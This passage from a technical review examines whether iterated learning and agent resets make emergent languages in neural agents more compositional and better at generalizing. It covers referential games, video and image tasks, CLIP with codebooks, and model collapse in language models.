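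Rita and colleagues came close to running the second experiment, but on unseen objects their best regularised listener still had about twice the co-adaptation loss of a reset listener. A fair comparison would match the two losses and then check whether ρ matches too.

In the third experiment, Zhou and colleagues froze the later layers of an image classifier at random values and retrained the earlier layers, generation after generation. This worked much better with new random values each generation than with the same values throughout, which suggests that the surviving features are those useful under varied conditions. Nobody seems to have tried the equivalent with agents that develop a language.

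A fifth experiment would vary the first language of the chain. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a study in which people learned relationships between two quantities from each other's answers. Within one to four generations, they settled on relationships in which one quantity rose in proportion to the other, whatever the first person had learned. If neural iterated learning works by amplifying a preference, chains that start from a compositional language and chains that start from an irregular one should end with about the same ρ. If the compositional chains kept a higher ρ indefinitely, resets would mainly be preserving structure the language already had.

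For CTD, it would be useful to compare games with one target and games with several, each with and without resets, in the same world and without a preset message length. If resets and multiple targets both work by making it harder to rely on memorised names for individual objects, resets should add little once there are several targets. If resets still raised ρ, they would have an effect that the game's design doesn't provide.

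## Does a compositional language generalize better?

In Ren and colleagues' world of 64 objects, ρ and held-out accuracy correlated at 0.928. This fits the usual argument for compositional languages, that agents can use them to name things they have never seen. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often treat compositionality as a precondition for generalizing. It adds that several groups had just reported emergent languages that generalize without compositionality. The most systematic of these reports is Chaabouni and colleagues' study, whose agents developed their languages without resets.

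### Large worlds

The worlds in their reconstruction game had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, so each world contained between 25 and 10,000 objects. The researchers withheld a tenth of the objects and tested only agents that had reached more than 99.9% accuracy on the rest.

Held-out accuracy depended mostly on the size of the world (rank correlation 0.86). In a world of 100 objects, the agents reconstructed none of the withheld objects. Smaller networks, which have less room to memorise, did no better. In the largest worlds, agents reconstructed nearly all the withheld objects. It didn't matter whether a world was large because it had many attributes or because each attribute had many values.

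A larger world also provides more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues ran a test with a fixed number. They drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, which had two attributes with 100, 140 or 200 values each, and trained agents on 9,000 of them. Accuracy on the held-out objects was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Agents saw each value with about 90 values of the other attribute in the smallest world and about 45 in the largest. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that agents generalize when they see each value in many combinations.

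The limits on message length and vocabulary may explain part of the drop. Each message had three positions and 100 symbols to choose from. An attribute with more than 100 values needs two positions, so two such attributes need four. In the worlds with 140 and 200 values per attribute, no unambiguous language could therefore keep the attributes in separate positions.

Work outside emergent communication also suggests that varied data matters. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks learn to generalize across compositional tasks when given more data and parameters, as long as the training data covers enough of the possible tasks.

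Without resets, Ren and colleagues' agents did little better than guessing on withheld objects. But their world was about as small as those in which Chaabouni and colleagues' agents failed to generalize, so Ren's agents might have generalized without resets in a much larger world.

### Codes that generalize without clear structure

Chaabouni and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their random starting points, usually ten for each combination of world and message format. They found a significant correlation between held-out accuracy and at least one measure of compositionality (ρ, posdis or bosdis) in only 4 of 141 combinations. But with ten runs, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.79 to be significant at the 1% level they used, so these tests would usually have missed a moderate correlation.

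The individual languages are stronger evidence. In the world with two attributes of 100 values, languages with a held-out accuracy above 98% had a posdis from 0.02 to 0.72 and a ρ from 0.11 to 0.64. The researchers tested one of the more regular languages, which had a posdis of 0.70 and a held-out accuracy above 99%, by shuffling the symbols in some positions across messages and measuring how often the listener still got each attribute right.

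| Positions left in place | First attribute | Second attribute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 68% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Position 3 nearly always encodes the first attribute, and position 2 usually encodes the second. But the speaker uses only 98 different symbols in position 3 and 96 in position 2, so some symbols must stand for more than one of an attribute's 100 values. Position 1 carries some information about both attributes and resolves the remaining ambiguity. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement" and compare it to human languages, in which many words are ambiguous without the rest of the phrase.

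Another language, with a posdis of only 0.05, generalized just as well, but its positions did not divide the attributes between them in this way. When any one of its positions was shuffled, the listener got both attributes right in at most 8% of cases. This language is not compositional in the sense used here, because what a symbol contributes depends on the other symbols. A language therefore does not need to be compositional to succeed on a random sample of withheld objects.

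Compositionality, as measured by posdis, may be nearly sufficient for generalization. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90% had a held-out accuracy above 0.80. The share was 50% for a bosdis above 0.5 and only 11% for a ρ above 0.5. These figures pool all the worlds, so they partly reflect world size. For instance, ρ tends to be higher when there are few possible messages, and few messages are enough only in small worlds. Many of the high-ρ languages therefore probably come from small worlds, where agents rarely generalize, whatever their language.

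### New listeners

Chaabouni and colleagues' other main result supports iterated learning. They took agents that had reached at least 0.80 held-out accuracy in the world of 10,000 objects, froze each speaker and trained new listeners on its language. The new listeners were recurrent networks like the original, much smaller recurrent networks, or feed-forward networks, which read the whole message at once.

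New listeners learned a language faster when it was more compositional. With messages of three symbols, the correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners like the original, 0.71 for small listeners and 0.35 for feed-forward listeners. The results for ρ were the same. The correlation weakened as messages got longer. With messages of 12 positions and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, only one correlation with the new listeners' held-out accuracy was significant, and it was negative (−0.28).

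For messages of three symbols, posdis also correlated at 0.80 with the held-out accuracy of new listeners of the same kind as the original. So structure did predict generalization when the listener had to learn a finished language from scratch. The original listener had learned alongside the speaker and could adapt to its irregularities, much as in Rita and colleagues' account of co-adaptation. A new listener's held-out accuracy is therefore better evidence about the language than the original pair's.

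Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that structure might arise by chance and then persist because it is easy to pass on. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn* (2023) compares deep neural networks with people and finds that both benefit similarly from compositional structure. A review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), reports such benefits in small recurrent networks, the language model GPT-3 and human learners.

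### Hand-made languages and other tasks

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, question even whether compositional languages are learned faster. They wrote the speaker's language by hand and trained only the listener. Each object had two attributes with 31 possible values each, and they withheld a fifth of the 961 objects from training.

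In the compositional language, the message for an object with the values $i_1$ and $i_2$ is simply those two numbers. In the entangled language, the message is

$$m_1 = i_1 - i_2 \pmod{31}, \qquad m_2 = i_1 + i_2 \pmod{31},$$

where "mod 31" means that counting starts again from 0 after 30. An object with the values 5 and 3 gets the message "5 3" in the compositional language and "2 8" in the entangled one. A listener can recover the values, since 8 + 2 is twice the first and 8 − 2 is twice the second. But one symbol alone reveals nothing about either attribute. If the first symbol is 2, the first attribute could still have any of its 31 values. This is a many-valued relative of the exclusive-or in the four-object world. Over all 961 objects, the entangled language has a posdis of 0 and a ρ of about −0.07, because objects that share an attribute never share a symbol.

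Depending on the task, the listener reported the two attributes, their difference and sum (mod 31), or a different linear mixture of them. The table shows the results for LSTM listeners.

| Task | Passes through the data, compositional | Passes through the data, entangled | Held-out accuracy, compositional | Held-out accuracy, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 5.3 | 20.1 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
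| Difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Other mixture | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the listener needs the difference and the sum, the entangled language is best because each symbol is one of the answers. In another experiment, the listener had to locate points on a disc. It learned as well from ordinary coordinates as from coordinates on a grid rotated by 45 degrees, because the network's last layer can easily learn a rotation. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no value apart from the task, and that researchers should perhaps aim directly for languages that are easy to learn and generalize well.

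The experiment breaks the link between compositionality and generalization by changing what the listener has to work out. In an ordinary reconstruction game, the listener needs the attributes themselves, and the compositional language scored 0.97 against 0.08. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept that compositionality helps only in relation to a task, but argue that the same factors matter in many real tasks, so that a word for water, for example, is more useful than a word for water on a windy day.

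The failure of the entangled language also seems to conflict with Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that a tangled code generalized almost perfectly. The main difference is probably that their speaker and listener trained together, so the surviving code was one the listener could decode, while Kharitonov and Baroni's listener had to learn a code that had not been adapted to it. The entangled language failed despite having a very short rule, so a short description does not guarantee that a network will generalize.

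### When ρ rises and accuracy falls

In Perkins's world of 100,000 objects, iterated learning raised ρ but lowered held-out accuracy. The drop with REINFORCE may be due to chance, because average accuracy without iterated learning was 0.65 ± 0.17.

The larger drop, from 0.97 to 0.56 with the smooth approximation to discrete symbols, may come from how much information the channel carries. The 4,096 possible messages can identify only about 4% of the objects, so the accuracy figures probably count attributes separately. A code that names three of the five attributes and sorts the ten values of a fourth into four groups gets about 70% of attributes right. The agents with the smooth approximation scored well above 70% before iterated learning, presumably because the listener received the speaker's probabilities for every symbol, which can carry far more information than the symbols themselves.

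In Perkins's version of iterated learning, new speakers train on discrete messages, which pushes their probabilities towards 0 and 1 and reduces how much of this extra information they can carry. Accuracy could then fall even if the structure of the language improved. Perkins did not test this explanation.

When the game used images, ρ and held-out accuracy rose together. The listener had to pick the picture with the right coloured shapes from a set of five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

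| Shapes in each picture | Held-out accuracy without → with iterated learning | ρ without → with iterated learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 → 0.95 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.46 → 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.18 → 0.23 | 0.04 → 0.19 |

With one shape, the test pictures showed familiar combinations in new positions, so the large gain in that row is not evidence that the agents generalized to new combinations. The tests with two or three shapes used new combinations, but the agents did barely better than guessing.

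### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina argue that Chaabouni and colleagues' test was too easy to reveal the benefits of structure. An agent that has seen a value paired with 90 others can handle the remaining ten without much of a rule. They therefore trained agents on 90% of the objects without a 0, but on only three objects that contained one: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A learner with a proper word for 0 should handle the other 196 objects that contain it.

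Chaabouni and colleagues' agents scored 0.91 on ordinary withheld objects and 0.00 on these. Auersperger and Pecina also tested networks with an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular parts of its input. These networks scored 0.98 and 0.42 on the same two tests, and their languages had a higher ρ (0.83 instead of 0.53) and posdis (0.71 instead of 0.32). Every run that passed the harder test had a high posdis or ρ, but some runs with a high posdis or ρ failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for generalization but not sufficient, the reverse of Chaabouni and colleagues' conclusion.

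There is good evidence that a compositional language is not sufficient for generalization. When Auersperger and Pecina gave the original type of listener a perfectly regular, hand-written language, it scored only 0.44 on the harder test. A smaller version of the same listener scored 0.81, so the language did not cause the low score.

The evidence that a compositional language is necessary for generalization is weaker. Most of the languages with low compositionality scores came from the original networks, which could not pass the test reliably even with a perfect language. The researchers also computed ρ and posdis on the special objects themselves. A speaker without a consistent symbol for 0 will probably score low on those objects and also fail the test, so the two results are not independent.

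### Regular enough

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, give another reason why structure and accuracy seem unrelated. They argue that ρ and posdis measure only how regular a language is, but a compositional language can vary, for example in its word order. Their agents described 15,625 events, each with a subject, verb and object, such as "Ollie loves Osgood". The thesis *Information Structure in Mappings* reprints the study.

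The agents reconstructed about 97.5% of randomly withheld events, and 73% to 82% in a harder test with unfamiliar combinations. Average ρ was only 0.14 to 0.21, depending on network size, but even a perfectly regular language that Conklin and Smith built for comparison had a ρ of 0.62. Among the small networks, messages in the run with the freest word order still usually had the verb at the start, the subject in the middle and the object at the end.

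Conklin and Smith treat success on new combinations as the sign that a language is compositional, so their claim that such languages reliably emerge can't settle whether compositional languages generalize better. Their results over the course of training are more useful. More regular languages did better on the harder generalization test early in training, but the link faded once the languages were regular enough for the task. Larger networks developed less regular languages without generalizing significantly better or worse.

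The 2024 review attributes the missing correlation in Chaabouni and colleagues' study to the use of ρ. That can't be the whole explanation, because posdis and bosdis showed no link either. Conklin and Smith's argument applies to posdis too, since posdis also penalises variation. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) extracts the smallest meaningful pieces of a language and counts how many attributes each one expresses. In a compositional language, most pieces should express one attribute, and emergent languages came fairly close to this. But the count had no obvious correlation with ρ, so these measures disagree too.

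### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Objects | What differs between runs | Link between structure and held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 64 | Length of training | 0.928 |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | 25 to 10,000 | Random starting point | Significant in 4 of 141 settings |
| Perkins | 1,089 and 100,000 | With or without iterated learning | Positive in the smaller world, negative in the larger |
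| Auersperger and Pecina | 10,000 | Type of network and starting point | No success on the harder test without a high posdis or ρ |
| Conklin and Smith | 15,625 | Size of network and starting point | Positive early in training, then fades |
| *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* | 25 | Random starting point | 0.43 |

Ren and colleagues varied how long the agents trained, and some of their agents trained too briefly to play the game at all. Chaabouni and colleagues excluded every run in which the agents had not mastered the training objects. If regularity matters mainly up to some threshold, as Conklin and Smith's results suggest, Ren and colleagues' design should produce a strong correlation between regularity and generalization, and Chaabouni and colleagues' design a weak one.

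Compositionality and generalization are sometimes linked even among runs that differ only in their starting points. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, posdis and ρ each had a correlation of 0.43 with held-out accuracy across 80 runs. A correlation of that size explains less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy, and Chaabouni and colleagues' ten-run tests would usually have missed it. The world also had only 25 combinations of properties, so compositional structure had more room to help than in a world where nearly every language generalizes.

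The number of possible messages complicates these comparisons because it can affect structure and accuracy differently. In the same 2026 study, agents with four symbols per message instead of two had higher held-out accuracy (87.1% instead of 76.7%) but were less likely to develop a compositional language (35% of runs instead of 54%). In Chaabouni and colleagues' worlds of 625 or more objects, agents needed on average at least 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects to learn the game, whereas a perfectly compositional code needs only one message per object. Increasing the number of possible messages did not hurt held-out accuracy, but it lowered ρ and bosdis. A study that mixes small and large channels can therefore find little or no link between structure and accuracy even if one exists at each size.

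To test whether iterated learning improves generalization beyond small worlds, one could run neural iterated learning in the world of 10,000 objects and use Auersperger and Pecina's test with the rare value. Ordinary held-out accuracy there is already high without resets, which leaves little room for improvement, but the original agents scored 0.00 on the rare-value test. The outcome is hard to predict, because a new speaker that trains only briefly may give the rare value a regular name or may never learn a name for it.

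## Images, video and tasks beyond the referential game

Most agents in the experiments so far received each attribute of an object as a separate block of numbers, which suggests how to divide up a message. Perkins's agents looked at pictures instead. Iterated learning still raised ρ, but the agents did barely better than guessing on pictures of new attribute combinations. Other researchers have tested how much iterated learning depends on the input, and some have applied it to networks that play no referential game.

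### Counting objects in a bag

Guo and colleagues gave their agents the same meanings in three forms. Each meaning was a bag of zero to five objects of type A and zero to five of type B. The speaker could use up to two letters from an alphabet of ten, and the listener had to pick the right bag out of 15. Some speakers received the two numbers as one-hot vectors, some saw a picture of the objects, and some received the objects as an unordered collection. Only the one-hot vectors represent the numbers explicitly.

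As described earlier, the languages became more compositional with one-hot vectors and pictures but not with collections. The final language for pictures still had irregularities. Pairs of agents that stayed together throughout did not develop a compositional language with any of the three inputs.

To explain the difference, Guo and colleagues taught three languages to new speakers and listeners. One was compositional, one used the same messages in shuffled order, and one came from a pair that had played without resets. The compositional language was the fastest to learn in nearly every case, but speakers learned the pair's language about as quickly with pictures, and listeners learned it faster with collections. Guo and colleagues conclude that iterated learning favours compositional languages only if listeners learn them fastest.

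This rule fits all three inputs, but three cases are too few to confirm it, since any other peculiarity of the collections would fit equally well. Guo and colleagues also set the speaker aside because they believed learning theory guarantees its preference for compositional languages. Ren later found such theories inadequate. In the 2020 experiments on neural iterated learning, resetting the speaker mattered more than resetting the listener.

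### Hearts in different places

*On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) compares small pictures of hearts with one-hot descriptions of the same hearts. The hearts vary in horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and size.

They withheld objects in two ways, each time marking half the values of each attribute as special and withholding every heart that combined two or more special values. The special values alternated with ordinary ones in the "interpolation" test and were the first half of the scale in the "extrapolation" test. With horizontal and vertical position as the only attributes, each test withholds 16 of 64 places. These are scattered among familiar places in the interpolation test and fill an entire corner of the picture in the extrapolation test.

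The choice of test greatly affected accuracy with pictures but didn't affect it with one-hot descriptions. The second result is expected because a one-hot code doesn't order the values, so relabelling them turns one test into the other. We therefore can't tell from held-out accuracy in a one-hot world whether agents would handle an unfamiliar region of a picture.

Denamganaï and Walker proposed that batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter update, acts as a transmission bottleneck, and they tested this without resetting any agents. Smaller batches reliably raised ρ with one-hot descriptions, but with pictures most differences were not significant.

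The comparison with a bottleneck is loose, because a learner in Kirby's simulations never saw most of the language, whereas a small batch limits only what the agents see in one update. The researchers also fixed the total at 480,000 training examples, so a batch size of 8 gave the agents 60,000 updates and a batch size of 80 would give them only 6,000. Smaller batches may have helped because the agents were updated more often or because each update was noisier.

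Denamganaï and Walker found that longer messages tended to go with higher ρ and accuracy, while larger vocabularies had little effect or a negative one. But Chaabouni and colleagues found that ρ fell as the number of possible messages grew. Their speakers learned by REINFORCE from one-hot inputs, while Denamganaï and Walker used a version of the smooth approximation to discrete symbols.

Across all their picture experiments, ρ during training had a rank correlation of only 0.136 with accuracy on withheld objects (p ≈ 0.30). The correlation tended to be positive for interpolation and negative for extrapolation. A high ρ is evidently not a reliable sign that agents will do well on new pictures.

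### Elasticity and friction from video

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Tomek Kaszyński used properties that a single picture may not reveal. The agents watched simulated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing on the ground. The slide depends on the ball's friction and the bounce on its elasticity. Each property had five values, giving 25 combinations, and the ball's colour and the lighting varied at random.

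Two speakers each saw a different video and sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five. The listener had to decide which ball was more elastic and which had more friction. Kaszyński withheld five combinations from training, chosen so that each individual value still appeared there, and counted an answer as correct only if both decisions were right.

The speakers started with pretrained vision. The videos first passed through DINOv2, a large image network whose parameters stayed fixed, and then through a small encoder. Before the game began, this encoder was trained for 100 passes to compare the balls directly, without messages. The listener also had a separate output for each property, so the training separated elasticity from friction even though the input did not. This makes the experiment a weaker test of the method than learning from raw video would be.

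Friction comparisons stayed at chance when a simple four-layer image network replaced DINOv2. Letting DINOv2 adapt during the game lowered held-out accuracy from 78.0% to 67.8% and the share of compositional runs from 60% to 40%.

The program reset only the listeners. Kaszyński called a run compositional if its posdis was above 0.4, because few runs scored just below that value. The table separates the resets from the other changes he made.

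| Speakers per video | Symbols per speaker | Resets | Compositional runs | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (from 25) | yes | 0% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 2 | no | 20% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 54% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 4 | yes | 35% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 2 | yes | 100% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 100% | 98.3% |

Resets did not raise average accuracy, even though compositional runs were more accurate than the others. The gap was only 3.4 points, so raising the share of compositional runs from 20% to 54% would raise the average by only about one point. With the 20 runs Kaszyński normally used per condition, chance could hide a gain of that size.

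Dividing the message into slots had a clearer effect on accuracy. One symbol from a vocabulary of 25 allows as many different messages as two symbols from a vocabulary of five, but accuracy was 6.5 points lower with the single symbol. A single symbol also can't have a separate position for each property, so none of those runs could count as compositional.

The largest gain came from adding speakers. In what Kaszyński calls the four-agent condition, four speakers shared each video, each seeing two of its eight frames and sending two symbols. All 80 runs became compositional. Giving the speakers random frames worked about as well (97.3%), so the result did not depend on which speaker saw which part of the video. Kaszyński reports no four-agent runs without resets, so it is unknown whether resets contributed.

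Kaszyński argues that the number of speakers matters and the size of the channel does not, because a single speaker sending four symbols did much worse than four speakers sending two symbols each. He describes the two setups as matched in capacity, but the four speakers can send 390,625 different messages and the single speaker only 625. The larger channel may therefore explain part of the gain in accuracy. It is less likely to explain the gain in compositionality, since going from two symbols to four made compositional runs rarer.

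Kaszyński also tested whether listeners could use the compositional structure. He froze a compositional speaker and trained new listeners to judge whether ball A's elasticity was greater than ball B's friction. They were right 93.8% of the time on withheld combinations, compared with 92.2% when speaker and listener trained together on this question and 87.5% when the speaker had only one symbol. He then blanked out one symbol at a time. Blanking ball A's elasticity symbol or ball B's friction symbol lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while blanking either of the others lowered it by less than 3.

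This is better evidence of structure than a high posdis, because it shows that listeners rely on the separate parts. A related test is harder to interpret. New listeners asked to state the ball's elasticity from a single message were right only 23% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Kaszyński concludes that the messages encode comparisons instead of values. But each speaker sees only its own video and has nothing to compare the ball with, so the failure needs another explanation.

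### Real footage and photographs

With real videos of objects hanging from springs, agents in two-agent runs identified the heavier of two unfamiliar objects 85.6% of the time. With falling objects, the agents had to compare both mass and bounciness. Compositional languages emerged more often with more agents, in 2 of 10 runs with one agent, 3 of 10 with two and 9 of 10 with four, but accuracy on both properties changed little, at 50.8%, 55.0% and 52.8%.

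The method failed when agents had to identify categories. The speaker saw a photograph from one of 100 classes, and the listener had to choose the matching class from five. The agents memorised a code for each of the 80 classes they trained on, and were right 27.5% of the time on the other 20, compared with 20% for guessing. Picking the class with the most similar DINOv2 features, without any messages, was right 50.2% of the time.

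Kaszyński describes this as a boundary between continuous properties, such as friction, and categories. That can't be the general rule, because colours and shapes in the original referential games are categories too. His other explanation, that the same value has to appear with many different values of the other attributes, is more convincing. A photograph's class doesn't appear in such combinations, and agents that only have to communicate the class have no reason to describe anything else.

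### Programs as messages

Researchers have also applied iterated learning to networks that were not designed to communicate. Elberg and colleagues describe these versions as replacing the referential game with another task, so that something inside the system has to serve as the language.

Vani and colleagues' system uses two networks to answer questions about images, such as "Is a triangle blue". The program generator turns the question into a program, a sequence of operations. The execution engine assembles small network modules, one for each operation, and applies them to the image. The programs are the language, the program generator is the speaker and the execution engine is the listener. If the generator uses the same module for different purposes in different questions, the module can't specialise, and the system fails on new kinds of question.

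For a small set of questions about coloured shapes, Vani and colleagues reset both networks in every generation. They trained the system on 7 types of question and tested it on 5 others. They also gave it a few correct programs, because it could not yet learn the task without any. The table shows results for two designs of the execution engine, averaged over three runs.

| Execution engine | Correct programs | New questions of known types, without → with resets | New types of question, without → with resets |
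|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-NMN | 20 | 0.645 → 0.756 | 0.616 → 0.648 |
| Tensor-NMN | 135 | 0.700 → 0.763 | 0.641 → 0.661 |
| Tensor-FiLM-NMN | 20 | 0.649 → 0.954 | 0.605 → 0.858 |
| Tensor-FiLM-NMN | 135 | 0.851 → 1.000 | 0.692 → 0.971 |

All of these systems answered the training questions perfectly, so the resets affected only how well they generalized. The size of the gain depended heavily on the execution engine, and also on spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Vani and colleagues applied this normalization to the program generator during the learning phase, and it made little difference without resets but a substantial one with them.

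Resetting the execution engine took too long with CLEVR, a much larger set of about 700,000 questions, because the engine needed more than a day of training to reach 95% accuracy. The researchers therefore reset only the program generator and supplied 100 correct programs. They then tested the systems on seven kinds of question that combine familiar phrases in new ways. Average accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.68 with one engine and from 0.60 to 0.70 with another. Accuracy improved on six of the seven kinds with both engines, though results varied a lot from run to run.

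Unlike the referential game, this test gave the language a target that the designers had chosen, because the correct programs stayed in the training data throughout, including the data that each generation passed to the next. The experiments show that resets help a system extend a structure from a few examples, but not that it would discover the structure on its own.

### Discrete layers inside a network

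Ren and colleagues (2023) created a language inside an ordinary network. They divided the network into a backbone, which turns the input into an internal vector, and a head, which uses the vector to solve a task. They added a layer between the two, called a simplicial embedding, which splits the vector into groups and turns each group into a probability distribution. Each group works like one position in a message, and its distribution covers the symbols that could appear there.

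In every generation, a new backbone learns to reproduce symbols sampled from the old backbone's probabilities, then trains on the task with a new head. The researchers first tested this on pictures of an object in a room, from which the network had to predict a number that depended on the colours of the floor, wall and object and on the object's size. On new combinations of these properties, neither the embedding nor the resets improved results alone, but together they gave a significant improvement. The resets also kept raising ρ after it had levelled off in the network with only the embedding.

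Ren and colleagues then predicted properties of molecules, a task for which nobody knows the right attributes in advance. The table gives test scores (higher is better) for two types of network that process molecules as graphs.

| Task | Network | Original | Embedding only | Embedding and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | GCN | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.1 |
| One property | GIN | 77.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
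| 128 properties | GCN | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.2 |
| 128 properties | GIN | 22.6 | 25.7 | 28.0 |

Here the embedding alone gave more than half of the gain in all four rows, and about three quarters in three of them. The researchers suggest that ordinary training on a complicated task may already push a network towards reusable rules, so the resets would add less.

In another test, they froze the backbones and measured how well a simple classifier could detect ten chemical structures, such as benzene rings, from the internal vectors. With embeddings and resets, the average score was 0.931 for backbones trained on all 128 properties, 0.927 for those trained on a tenth of the molecules, and 0.867 for those trained on only one property. A demanding task therefore seems to matter more than a large amount of data.

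### Images and captions

In *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning to CLIP, a widely used system with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP learns by matching each image with its caption among many others, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a referential game. But it often fails to distinguish captions that combine the same words differently, for example when two people in a picture swap the colours of their clothes.

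The encoders in an ordinary CLIP model exchange unrestricted vectors, so the researchers added a shared codebook with 16,384 entries and required both encoders to build their output from a small selection of them. The codebook serves as the language, although the captions are in English.

Every 6,000 steps, a new text encoder replaced the old one. It learned from its predecessor for 1,000 steps while the codebook stayed fixed, then trained normally with the image encoder for the next 5,000. The image encoder kept its parameters at each replacement. The procedure combines listener reset with the learning phase of neural iterated learning.

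The table compares the systems after training on CC3M and CC12M, two collections of images and captions. It reports the average score over ten tests of compositional understanding and the average over the three parts of SugarCrepe, where the system must choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one.

| Score and training data | CLIP | Codebook only | Codebook and resets |
|---|---|---|---|
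| Ten tests, CC3M | 30.3 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Ten tests, CC12M | 35.1 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| SugarCrepe, CC3M | 59.7 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| SugarCrepe, CC12M | 65.9 | 67.3 | 69.9 |

The paper gives the first average as 28.3, but the ten scores behind it average 30.3, so the codebook contributed less than the printed figures suggest. Resets account for most of the gain in three of the four rows. In the fourth, SugarCrepe after training on CC3M, the codebook gave about three quarters of the gain. The abstract reports gains on SugarCrepe of 4.7% and 4.0%, but the first is a relative increase, from 59.7 to 62.5, and the second is a difference of 4 points.

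The gains are also smallest on the part of SugarCrepe that swaps words, where one would most like to see them. Resets lowered the score there from 54.9 to 54.5 after training on CC3M and raised it from 59.5 to 62.9 after training on CC12M, where guessing would give 50. The paper does not report how much scores vary between runs, and Zheng and colleagues say that training can be unstable because each new text encoder starts from random parameters.

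Other results match the experiments with referential games. Generations of 6,000 steps worked better than those of 3,000 or 12,000. New text encoders learned faster from image encoders that had been through more generations, just as Li and Bowling's speakers became easier to learn from. A model trained with resets but no codebook scored 28.0 on the ten tests, worse than ordinary CLIP. As with the simplicial embeddings, resets helped only when the networks had something like a limited vocabulary.

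### A language model that learns from its own output

In all these systems, success at a task shows whether the language still works. Language models that train repeatedly on their own output have no such test, and they lose diversity and quality, a problem known as *model collapse*. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu Ming Yiu treat this as iterated learning without communication.

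They ran chains of ten generations with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on them. Every learner therefore started with the same biases, as in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, but these learners already knew English.

They measured structure with a metric related to ρ that compares the meanings of sentences with their grammatical form. It is high if sentences that describe similar relations, such as someone giving something to someone, have similar grammar. They compared chains that kept all the passages, a random 70%, or the best 70%. The best passages were those a larger model scored highest on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent and whether they kept their meaning when summarised. The table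 gives the results for LLaMA-2.

| Passages kept | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | – | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| All, starting from very regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Without a filter, structure increased and then fell well below its starting level. Accuracy on a separate test of new sentence combinations also rose, from 0.34 to 0.39, and then fell to 0.21. Random filtering did not help, so the benefit of keeping the best passages did not come from training on less text.

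Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that structure rises early because learners prefer simple patterns. To rule out the possibility that the first generations merely removed irregularities from the original text, they started another chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Structure still rose, but by only 0.02, compared with 0.06 in the chain that started from natural text, so removing irregularities may explain much of the difference. The later fall in structure is much clearer than the rise. Both chains ended at almost the same level, which fits the idea that repeated learning draws languages towards the learners' preferences, wherever they start.

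The language lost structure but became more regular in some respects. In the unfiltered chain, the share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 87%, while filtering by quality held it to 71%. Without filtering, rare irregular forms became regular within three generations ("wrung" became "wringed"), but "went" mostly survived, much as common meanings kept their irregular signals in De Ponte and colleagues' simulations. Learning alone simplified the language even when this reduced what it could express, just as it had when people passed on the alien language without communicating.

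The filter partly replaces the game, but it works differently. In neural iterated learning, the speaker's parameters change when the listener understands it, so a speaker can invent a new name for an object that shared its name with another. The filter does not reply to the language model and can only select from passages the model has already written. Whoever designs the scoring decides which kinds of structure count. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge that their evaluator is not a conversation partner and that other scoring tasks might preserve other parts of the language.
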